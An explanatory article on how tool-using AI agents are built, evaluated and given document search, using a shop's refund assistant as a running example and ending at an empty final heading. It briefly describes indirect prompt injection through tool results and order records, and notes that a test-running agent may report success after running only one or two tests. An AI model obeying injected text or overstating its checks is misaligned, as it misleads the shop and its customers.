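# AI agents that use search and tools: how they are built, evaluated and secured

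## How a tool-using agent works

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to outside software. Someone gives it a task, and the model picks a step, such as searching a set of documents or querying a database. Other software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model reads before picking the next step. The loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". A chatbot that searches the web and a program that repairs faults in a code repository both fit this definition. Some companies also use the word "agent" for systems in which a programmer fixed the order of the steps beforehand, which Anthropic calls workflows.

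Suppose an online shop uses such an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has four tools, which are functions that run outside the model at its request: one searches the shop's policy documents, one looks up an order, one issues a refund and one e-mails the customer. This is an ordinary job for an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* names customer support, with access to order histories and the power to issue refunds, as one of two especially promising uses. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes a refund for a lost order among its first examples.

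### What goes into the model and what comes out

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Software selects one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a reply. A model of this kind produces only text, so on its own it cannot open a database or send a message. It also retains nothing from one request to the next, so anything that should influence the reply has to be in the input every time.

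The context window limits the size of that input. According to Anthropic's developer page *Context windows*, the reply counts towards the limit, as does everything in the request: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message so far, the documents, the tool results and the tool descriptions. Recent Claude models have room for a million tokens. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) equated 16,000 tokens with about 20 pages of text, and at that rate a million tokens is about 1,250 pages. However, models recall details less accurately as the input grows.

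To offer the model a tool, the developer adds a tool definition to the input. It has a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The refund tool might look like this, in the JSON notation that most providers use:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the card that paid for it. Look up the order first.",
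  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The model reads a tool's definition as text. OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, in a syntax its models were trained on, and bills them as input. The model receives the definition and later the result, but never the code that produces the result.

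When a tool seems useful for the task, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and values for its arguments, here `issue_refund` with order 4417 and the amount 38. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own", so no money has moved yet. The request goes to the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs the tool calls, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. Since every action passes through the harness, a developer can check a request there, refuse it or hold it for a person to approve. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments match the tool's schema, but a request that matches the schema can still name the wrong order.

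The loop takes only a few lines of code. As long as the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the conversation, and sends the updated conversation back to the model. An output without a tool call normally means the model has finished. The loop can also end because the reply reached its length limit or the model declined to continue, and developers commonly set a maximum number of rounds. For some tools, such as web search, the provider runs the loop on its own servers. The model still requests each call and software still runs it, but the developer usually sees the searches only after they have happened.

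An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on 116 questions about long earlier conversations. Using the same keyword search, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% of the questions correctly in one harness and 76.7% in another, a difference of 19 questions. The better harness, which was the researchers' own, also gave the model fifteen retrieved passages before the loop began, which may explain part of the gap.

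### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness combines the shop's standing instructions, the four tool definitions and the customer's message into the model's first input. The model responds with a call to `get_order` for number 4417. The harness runs the shop's database query and gets back the order record, which lists one kettle at $38, delivered nine days ago, and the customer's e-mail address.

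The harness then sends the entire first input again, followed by the model's tool call and the order record. The model responds with a call to `search_policies` with the query "item damaged on arrival". The search finds two passages in the shop's policy. One grants a full refund for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and the other requires a photograph for claims above $100. Both enter the context window in full, although the photograph rule doesn't apply to a $38 kettle.

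With the order and the rules in its context, the model requests a call to `issue_refund`. Huyen, in an essay adapted from the book *AI Engineering* (2025), distinguishes read-only actions, which let an agent perceive its surroundings, from write actions, which change them. The earlier calls were all read-only, so the refund is the first write action in this task. The harness passes the call to the payment service, receives a confirmation number and appends it to the conversation. In the fourth round, the model requests a second write action, an e-mail to the address in the order record, and the mail system confirms that it has accepted the message. The fifth output contains no tool call, only a sentence telling the customer that $38 is on its way. The harness displays the sentence and the loop ends.

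The task took five runs of the model and four tool calls. By the last run, the context window held everything from the standing instructions to the mail system's receipt, and the harness had sent the tool definitions five times. The model could have needed one fewer run if it had requested the order and the policy search together; OpenAI advises developers to write harnesses that can handle several calls at once. If the payment service had rejected the refund, its error message would have entered the context as text, just as the confirmation did, and the model would have chosen its next step from there. The confirmation number is the model's only evidence that the refund took place. If a faulty harness had reported success without moving any money, the model would very probably still have sent the e-mail.

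### Where the design came from

The habit of pasting search results into a model's input goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted a model to draw on knowledge that people could inspect and replace, instead of relying only on what training had stored in its parameters. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, one component, the retriever, picked out a handful of relevant passages, and a second, the generator, read the question joined to a passage and wrote an answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x was

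p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

summed over the retrieved passages z, so that a passage counted for more the more relevant the retriever rated it. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, this version answered 44.5% correctly, against 34.5% for a far larger model, T5-11B, that worked from memory. Replacing the collection of passages updated the system's knowledge without retraining. But the search was a fixed stage ahead of the writing. The generator had no means of asking for a second one.

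Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the model in charge of the searching. They gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples in which a written thought, an action and an observation followed one another, and then let it continue the pattern on new questions. It had three actions: open a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. In their notation the model chooses action a_t on the basis of the context

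c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

which is the full record of earlier observations o and actions a. The refund assistant's growing input is the same thing. A thought, in this scheme, is an action that changes nothing outside the model and only adds to the context.

ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy at checking claims against Wikipedia, compared with 56.3% for the same model reasoning without tools. On questions that required combining several articles, it did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues then read 50 failed attempts by each method from the second test. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% came from faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same step, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Anyone who tests an agent today still has to look for these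 two kinds of failure.

ReAct relied on examples in the prompt, whereas in *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the model to use tools. They had GPT-J, a fairly small model, insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and they ran the calls. They kept a call only if seeing it with its result reduced the model's error in predicting the following words by at least a set threshold. The comparison was with the lower of two errors, one with no call and one with the call but no result. Training on the resulting text taught the model when to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search or a question-answering system. In use, whenever the model wrote the symbol that announces a result, software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the answer and resumed the model. On three tests of factual recall, it beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size. It was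 not yet an agent, because Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input to keep the model from calling tools endlessly.

Commercial providers soon built this ability into their models. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had trained to detect when a function was needed and respond with its arguments in JSON, so developers no longer had to teach each model their own format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, followed in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), it replaces separate connectors for every data source with a single protocol.

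As of late 2026, Anthropic supplies ready-made tool definitions that let its models run shell commands, edit files and operate a desktop or a browser. Within a single request, the model can search the web several times, reading each batch of results and deciding whether to search again before the developer's software receives any reply. OpenAI's recent models can also search a large catalogue of tools and load the ones a task needs.

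### Instructions and data in one stream

To combine the question with the retrieved passage, Lewis and colleagues "simply concatenate them". Today's harnesses add labels to the text. In the format that OpenAI publishes for its open-weight gpt-oss models, every message has a role, such as system, developer, user or assistant, and training can teach a model to give some roles more weight than others. But the labels are also tokens, in the same sequence as the text they mark. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

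For the refund assistant, this means that the shop's rules, the customer's complaint, the policy passages and any note a courier left in the order record all reach the model as one stream of text. Only the shop's rules come from someone with the authority to give the model orders, but nothing in how the model processes its input enforces that. When OpenAI announced function calling in June 2023, it warned that text returned by a tool could steer a model into unintended actions. Security specialists call this attack indirect prompt injection.

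## Choosing between a fixed workflow and an agent

The refund assistant chose every step itself, although its developer could have written most of those steps in ordinary code. A developer can design a system for a job like this in four ways, each leaving more decisions to the model than the last. The program can call the model once, with search results already in the input. It can run a workflow of several calls in a fixed order. It can give the job to one agent. Or it can give the job to several agents that divide it among themselves.

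Anthropic's *Building effective agents* set out most of the vocabulary in December 2024. It advises starting with the simplest design and adding to it only when the addition demonstrably improves results, since further model calls usually add delay and expense. For many applications, a single call with search and a few worked examples is enough. For example, answering a customer who asks how long returns take requires only one passage from the returns policy.

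### The common workflows

Prompt chaining splits a task into a fixed sequence of model calls, each working on the output of the one before. Code can check the intermediate results, for example by testing an outline against set criteria before the next call turns it into a document. The chain takes longer than a single call, but each call handles a simpler task.

Routing sorts incoming requests and sends each kind to its own prompt and tools, so it depends on sorting the requests correctly. Anthropic's example is customer service, with separate paths for general questions, refund requests and technical support. A developer can improve the refund prompt without making the answers to technical questions worse, and can send easy questions to a cheaper model.

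Parallelization runs several calls at once. The calls may do different jobs, such as answering a customer and screening the customer's message for abuse, or they may all do the same job, with the result decided by vote. Several calls that check the same code for security holes will probably find more holes than a single call would, and the developer can set how many calls must flag a hole before the system raises an alarm.

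In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one model call writes a draft and another criticizes it, in a loop. This works well when criticism improves the draft and a model can supply that criticism, as in literary translation. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, which is the closest to an agent, a central model divides the task, passes the parts to other calls and combines their results. It suits changes to a large program, where nobody knows beforehand how many files need editing.

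Workflows are predictable, and a developer can test their steps one at a time. An agent is less predictable and harder to test, but it can handle tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance. In debugging, for example, the next file to open depends on what the last test showed. Anthropic recommends agents for such open-ended problems but warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound.

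### How errors add up over many steps

Errors can compound over many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the task, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a run of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a run of seventy about 50%. At 95% per step, those figures fall to about 60% and 3%. To complete seventy steps 90% of the time, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.85% per step.

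Real steps aren't independent, though, and this alone makes the answer very uncertain. If we know only that each of seventy steps goes right in 99% of runs, the share of runs with no error could be anywhere from 30% to 99%. It is 30% if no run contains more than one error, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. Steps also change in difficulty as a run goes on. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), an analysis of when to split work between agents, treats accuracy per step as dependent on how much text is already in the context. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

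The other assumption, that one failure ruins the task, is usually too pessimistic, because an agent reads the result of each step and can try again. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that telling an agent a tool was failing and letting it adapt worked "surprisingly well". The system also saved checkpoints so that a run could resume from the point of failure. Recovering from errors makes success much more likely. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five errors, it completes a seventy-step task about 87% of the time.

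An agent can repeat a bad search, but it can't undo some errors, such as sending a wrong e-mail. The formula shows why long chains of unchecked steps are risky, but it poorly predicts how often a particular agent will succeed. To measure that, a developer has to run the whole task many times and count the successes.

### When several agents are better than one

The case for using several agents instead of one rests mostly on research tasks. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent splits a question into parts and starts subagents, each with its own context window, to search in parallel. Anthropic found that this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. The system found the answers when asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent, which searched one company after another, did not.

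In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many. On a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. So multi-agent systems may outperform single agents mainly because they are a convenient way to use more tokens.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this by holding the number of reasoning tokens equal. They began with a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents in a group pass to one another. The messages are made from C, so they can't hold any information about the answer that C lacks:

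I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A single agent that uses its context perfectly can therefore do at least as well as a group working from summaries. If the agent uses a long or cluttered context poorly, this guarantee no longer holds and a group may do better.

One set of experiments compared a single model call with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. The single call was the best design, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. But a single call without tools isn't an agent in the usual sense, so the result is better evidence about dividing up reasoning than about dividing up searches.

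*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with tools in 260 combinations of model, task and design, giving single agents and groups comparable limits on the number of rounds. On a financial analysis test, a lead agent with subordinates succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every multi-agent design did worse than the single agent, and the worst succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with the single agent's 56.8%. In one task, a single agent crafted a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

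Across all six tests, the groups did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent and used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, but on a test of office tasks, one kind of group improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9%. They tested models from 2025. Newer models solve more tasks alone, so if the pattern holds for them, groups now help on fewer tasks.

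*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published multi-agent designs with a single agent on ten standard tests, using the same older model, GPT-4.1, throughout. One design scored higher than the single agent, 79.70% to 76.65%, but used 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five scored lower. One of them used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent, the most of any design, and on 371 arithmetic problems, discussion among its agents turned 36 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. However, on a separate set of 165 tasks that needed web search and file reading, a design with four fixed stages, from planning to the written reply, solved 77 tasks to the single agent's 62, using fewer tokens. That was a single run, but it is some evidence for fixed structure on the kind of task people tend to use agents for.

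The extra cost of using several agents varies a lot. In an application that explains health check-up results, *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports that using several agents cost 2.02 times as much per question, about 1.9 cents instead of 1, and took 1.31 times as long. Time increased less than cost because some of the agents ran at the same time. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens. It also describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems before finding that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well.

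Anthropic now recommends using several agents in three situations: when irrelevant material is crowding the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when one agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. It advises dividing work by the information each agent needs. An agent that writes software should also write its tests, because a separate agent wouldn't have the reasoning behind the code. A separate agent that only runs existing tests needs little background and often works well, although it may report success after running only one or two tests.

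The task length at which it becomes worth splitting work among agents depends on how much accuracy an agent loses as its context fills and how much is lost in a handoff, both of which a developer can measure. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* works this out for a chain in which each agent does one step and passes the job on. Beyond a certain length, the chain is more accurate than a single agent only if the accuracy lost to a full context eventually exceeds the accuracy lost in one handoff; otherwise, no task is long enough to justify the chain.

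### What companies had deployed by late 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked people who build agents what they had put into service. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot. All 20 interview cases served real users, 14 in production and 6 in pilots.

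Most of these systems had little freedom. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of steps beforehand. One health-care system always looks up insurance coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. The model makes choices only within each stage. By Anthropic's definitions, this is a workflow with small agents inside it. Only one team let its agent explore without a set plan, and that agent ran in an isolated test environment. In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

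The teams also kept the technology simple. Fourteen of the 20 used models without further training, partly because they would have to repeat the training whenever the provider released a new version. Seventeen used closed commercial models. People wrote the prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help, in 79% of surveyed systems. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams built their software without an agent framework (a ready-made library for running the loop), whereas 61% of survey respondents used one. The teams that didn't use one said that frameworks fitted badly with their internal systems, that the basic loop is easy to write, and that company security rules forbade some outside libraries.

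Two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, since many ran in the background on work that takes a person far longer. The most common motive was productivity, which 80% of respondents named. Among those who had compared their agent with an alternative, such as conventional software or human labour, 83% preferred the agent.

Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the main difficulty, and that teams dealt with it largely by restricting what agents could do. One agent that investigates faults in running systems has read-only access, so it writes bug reports and engineers decide what to change. The same team built a wrapper interface that gives the agent a few simple operations and hides the production systems behind them. Other teams tested an agent's changes in an isolated copy of the system first, or limited the agent to its user's permissions. Many released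 agents to their own employees before customers, because employees can spot errors and the errors do less harm there. Just over half of the surveyed systems served employees. Teams mostly treated security as a by-product of these restrictions, although 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data.

In 75% of the interview cases, the team had no benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, to test against. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the outputs and 52% used a model as a grader, usually alongside a person.

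The sample has clear weaknesses. Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, mostly in the Americas, and advertised the survey at events on agents and on social media. Every question was optional, so the figure for steps is based on 60 answers. The interviews covered only systems that had reached users. They show that successful teams restrict their agents, but without a comparable group of failed systems, we can't tell whether the restrictions caused the success.

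### Whether agents have gained more freedom since

In programming, some users have given agents more independence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had switched from approving each action to watching for problems.

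Anthropic estimated that, in other companies' software built on its models, 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. A model classified the calls without information about what happened outside the requests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where tests catch many mistakes and a developer can usually restore an earlier version, whereas a mistaken refund is harder to undo.

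Surveys from the rest of 2026 disagree on whether companies are giving agents more autonomy. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports on 1,100 technology professionals whose use of agents at work had risen sharply, while most of their organizations still limited what agents could do alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports less willingness to let agents make changes without human approval. In July, 75% of respondents whose organizations ran autonomous agents either let some changes go live on automated checks alone or were building towards it. In August the figure was 56%, and the share expecting to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42%. The two surveys had different, self-selected respondents, and August's had only 140, so the size of the fall is doubtful. In November, Pogorelec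 (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported that over half of 3,600 decision-makers had AI that could act on its own, and that 87% saw a gap in approval and control. Companies are using more agents, but there's no good evidence that agents outside programming now run with much less supervision than Pan and colleagues found.

### Which design suits the refund assistant

Most of the shop's refund requests need the same steps, so those steps can be fixed in code. One model call reads the customer's message and extracts the order number and the complaint. Code then fetches the order and searches the policy. A second call judges whether the policy covers the claim, code checks the amount and issues the refund, and a third call writes the e-mail. This workflow uses three model calls where the agent needed five, and it can never issue a refund before looking up the order.

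The expected error rate supports the same choice. If each of the agent's four tool calls succeeded 99% of the time and the agent corrected no mistakes, about 40 in every 1,000 requests would have at least one error. Two of the four calls move money or send a message, so the agent can't count on being able to correct a mistake afterwards.

The fixed workflow fails when a customer has lost the order number, received two damaged parcels, or wants a replacement for one item and money back for another. Writing a branch for every such case would take too long to be worthwhile, so an agent justifies its extra cost here. A sensible design sorts the messages first. Policy questions go to a single model call with search, plain refunds to the workflow, and the rest to an agent, with a person approving unusual payments.

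Using several agents would add little, because the job is short, its steps depend on one another and there are only four tools. Anthropic suggests a separate order-lookup agent for a support system in which each lookup adds over 2,000 tokens of irrelevant history. The main agent then sees only a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. But a lookup tool that returns only the fields needed for a refund would also keep out the irrelevant history, without another model. A shop that would rather run one agent for everything can still build in part of the workflow by having the harness reject any refund for an order the agent hasn't looked up.

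## Giving the agent search over documents

When the refund assistant called `search_policies`, the tool returned two passages, and the model used only those to judge the customer's claim. A search tool can use anything from plain text matching to a second agent. The search method largely determines which text the model receives, what each question costs and how much work it takes to keep the collection up to date.

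Search specialists judge results by recall, the share of relevant passages that the search returned, and precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant. Suppose a customer reports that a $140 coffee machine arrived broken. Four passages of the shop's policy are relevant to the claim: the refund rule for damaged goods, the photograph rule for claims above $100, the rule on return postage and the list of makers who handle their own repairs. The search returns five passages, including three of these four and two about parcels lost in the post. Its recall is 3/4, or 75%, and its precision is 3/5, or 60%.

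The two stray passages waste some tokens. The missing one could do more harm, because if it is the photograph rule, the agent will pay a claim it should have queried. Returning more passages usually raises recall and lowers precision. An agent can also search again in different words, but it is likely to do so only if something in the results suggests that a passage is missing.

### How each method finds text

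The simplest method is exact matching. `grep`, a standard Unix program, prints every line that contains a given string or fits a given pattern. It needs no preparation and reads the current files. A search for "4417" finds every mention of that order, but a search for "cracked" finds nothing if the policy only has the word "damaged". `grep` doesn't rank lines by relevance, so a search for a common word can bury the useful line under hundreds of others.

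BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the query words they contain. It needs an index of which words occur in which documents, and ordinary software can build one without a language model. The score of a document D for a query Q is

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, D) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl) )

summed over the words t in the query. Here f(t, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length and avgdl is the average length in the collection. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If n of the N documents contain the word, it is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). In a policy of 40 passages, a word found in one passage, such as "kettle", gets a weight of 3.31, and a word found in 30, such as "refund", gets 0.30.

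The setting k₁ controls how much repeating a word raises a document's score. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word score 1.7 times as much as one when k₁ is 0.9, and 7.4 times as much when k₁ is 25. The setting b, between 0 and 1, controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents, which contain more words of every kind.

BM25's settings, k₁ and b, can matter more than the choice of search method. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave GPT-5.4 a BM25 search over web documents averaging about 5,200 words. The agent answered 64% of 100 questions correctly with their software's defaults (k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4) and 82% with k₁ = 25 and b = 1. They tuned the settings on questions from the same test, so other collections need their own tuning and may gain less.

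Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software computes a vector for every passage beforehand and one for each query, and returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Semantic search can match "arrived cracked" to a passage about goods damaged in transit, although the two share no words. It also tends to return passages on the right topic with the wrong content, such as last year's refund rule.

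Hybrid search runs keyword and embedding search together and merges the lists. One common way to merge them, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a passage 1/(60 + r) points for rank r in a list and adds its points across both lists. A passage that comes second in one list and third in the other gets 0.032 points, so it ranks above a passage that comes first in one list but is missing from the other, which gets 0.016.

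The OpenSearch project, which develops an open-source search engine, compared keyword search (BM25), embedding search and a hybrid of the two on 13 public datasets. It ran each method on the original queries and on versions rewritten by Claude Opus 4.6. Hybrid search with rewriting ranked documents best on eight of the 13 datasets. On a dataset where the task is to find counter-arguments, however, rewriting cut BM25's ranking score from 0.42 to 0.28, probably because it diluted words that already matched well. The test used an old embedding model, so a newer one might do better.

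A reranker can then reorder the results. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind, a model that takes the query and one document together and outputs a score for the pair. The model has to run once for every candidate, so developers apply it to a short list from a faster search. Reranking helps agents because a search often returns more text than they can usefully read.

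A graph index stores people, products and other entities along with the relations between them. In most versions, a language model extracts these from every passage in advance. A search can then follow links, for example from a kettle to its maker and from the maker to a repair agreement in another document.

Finally, an agent can explore the files itself, as programming agents do. It lists folders, runs `grep`, opens whatever looks promising and chooses its next search from what it has read. This method needs no index, but each time the agent looks at the files, the model has to run again.

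### How the size of the collection changes the ranking

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well these methods work as a collection grows in *BM25 Wins at Scale*. They used 500 questions about a fictional company's e-mails, chats, tickets and wiki pages. They made 28 versions of the collection, ranging from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, and scored BM25 on nine. Every version contained all the relevant documents and about 420 misleading ones, so only the amount of other material changed. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote all the answers. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right one scored the percentage of the expected facts it contained.

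| Documents | BM25 | File-exploring agent | Embedding search | Best graph index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 | 50.5 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 | not built |

At the smallest collection size, the file-exploring agent's lead over BM25 was within the margin of error, and the agent used 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,800 for BM25. By about 7,000 documents, BM25 had caught up. The best graph index took 724 million tokens to build for 131,876 documents and still scored 14 points below BM25. Another graph method, LightRAG, reached only 2,254 documents. Wang and colleagues estimated that indexing the full collection with it would take about 102 billion tokens and four years on a single machine.

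The file-exploring agent fell behind because it stopped finding the right documents. At full size, it found at least one relevant document for 39% of a sample of 150 questions, compared with 72% for BM25. When it found one, it answered well. Wang and colleagues then replaced its file tools with a BM25 search tool and a tool for reading the results. Its score rose from 36.9 to 69.4, and its token use fell from 895,000 per question to 101,000. BM25 without an agent scored 54.8 on the same questions, so letting the model search repeatedly with a ranked search tool added almost 15 points.

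BM25 will overtake file exploration at a different point in other systems. Wang and colleagues tested one mid-sized model on one synthetic company, with a limit of 80 model calls per question. The file-exploring agent reached that limit on 31% of questions over the full collection. Its `grep` tool accepted only fixed strings and returned up to 30 file names, without the matching lines. The embedding model was small, and embedding search was especially hurt by misleading documents, which resembled the right ones but had a wrong date, version or decision. When the researchers reworded the questions, BM25 still beat embedding search, by 63.9 to 51.8 on the smallest collection.

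*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that file exploration, which it calls direct corpus interaction, did better than embedding search. The test set, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 hard questions about 100,195 web documents, and most answers depend on combining several clues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% correctly with shell commands, for $1,016, and 69.0% with embedding search, for $1,440. The file-exploring agent correctly answered 176 questions that the other agent missed, and on 142 of those the other agent had found at least one relevant document. The advantage therefore came mostly from what the agent did with the documents, such as checking exact phrases and reading the lines around a match. But the two agents also ran in different harnesses, which may account for part of the gap.

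Li and colleagues also saw accuracy fall as the collection grew. On 100 of the questions, doubling the collection to 200,000 documents cut accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. At 400,000, accuracy was 37.5%, and the average number of tool calls had risen from 38.5 to 122.4. This kind of exploration can take up to an hour per question, according to *GrepSeek* (2026).

Ranking can make file exploration practical on larger collections. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes an agent that searches with `grep` but uses an embedding model to choose which files `grep` reads first and which matches the agent sees. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-5.4 mini answered 84% correctly this way with 24 tool calls per question, compared with 78% and 99 calls for plain file exploration. With a million documents, it still answered 79% correctly.

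### Returning results inline or in a file

A harness can put search results directly into the model's input, or write them to a file and give the model only the file's location. Using a file keeps long results out of the context window, but the model then needs another step to open or search it.

Sen and colleagues, whose 116 questions about old conversations appeared earlier, tested both arrangements with ten combinations of model and harness. When results came back inline, `grep` beat embedding search in all ten, by margins ranging from 1.7 points (Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code) to 23.3 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the researchers' own harness). When results went to files, embedding search won in five of the ten. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness dropped from 93.1% with inline `grep` results to 55.2% with the same results in files. The search was no worse, so the model must have had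 trouble with the extra step.

These results favour `grep` on a task with only 39 to 66 past conversations to search per question, where many answers were exact dates, counts or names that a text match can find. The researchers' own harness also supplied fifteen passages from an embedding search at the start, so its `grep` condition had some help from embeddings.

Sen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they varied the number of irrelevant conversations. With the full set, which should match the first experiment, this harness lost its 16-point lead over Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Using `grep`, the model scored 89.7% in the researchers' harness and 94.0% in Claude Code. Claude Code may have run its searches differently the second time. These results don't show which harness is better.

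### Whether the agent should control the search

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a system that followed a fixed sequence of search steps. The fixed system decided whether a question needed a search, rewrote the query, retrieved documents and reranked the top 20. The agent had one search tool and could skip it, reword the query or search again. The comparison used four public datasets covering general questions, finance, English grammar and fact-checking.

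The agent reworded queries better than the fixed system, with an average ranking score of 55.6 compared with 52.8. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. But when the fixed system also used its reranker, it scored 49.5 to the agent's 43.9 on the two datasets tested. The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents those searches returned were ones it already had. On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the fixed system and took 1.5 times as long.

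Wang and colleagues found a large benefit from repeated searching, while Ferrazzi and colleagues found almost none. The two studies used different questions. In Ferrazzi and colleagues' datasets, a question has between 1.2 and 2.6 relevant documents on average, so one good search often finds them all. They also scored only the agent's last search, which gives no credit for documents found in earlier searches. Their models, GPT-4o and the Qwen3 family, are older and may have been less likely to keep searching.

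### Why the studies disagree

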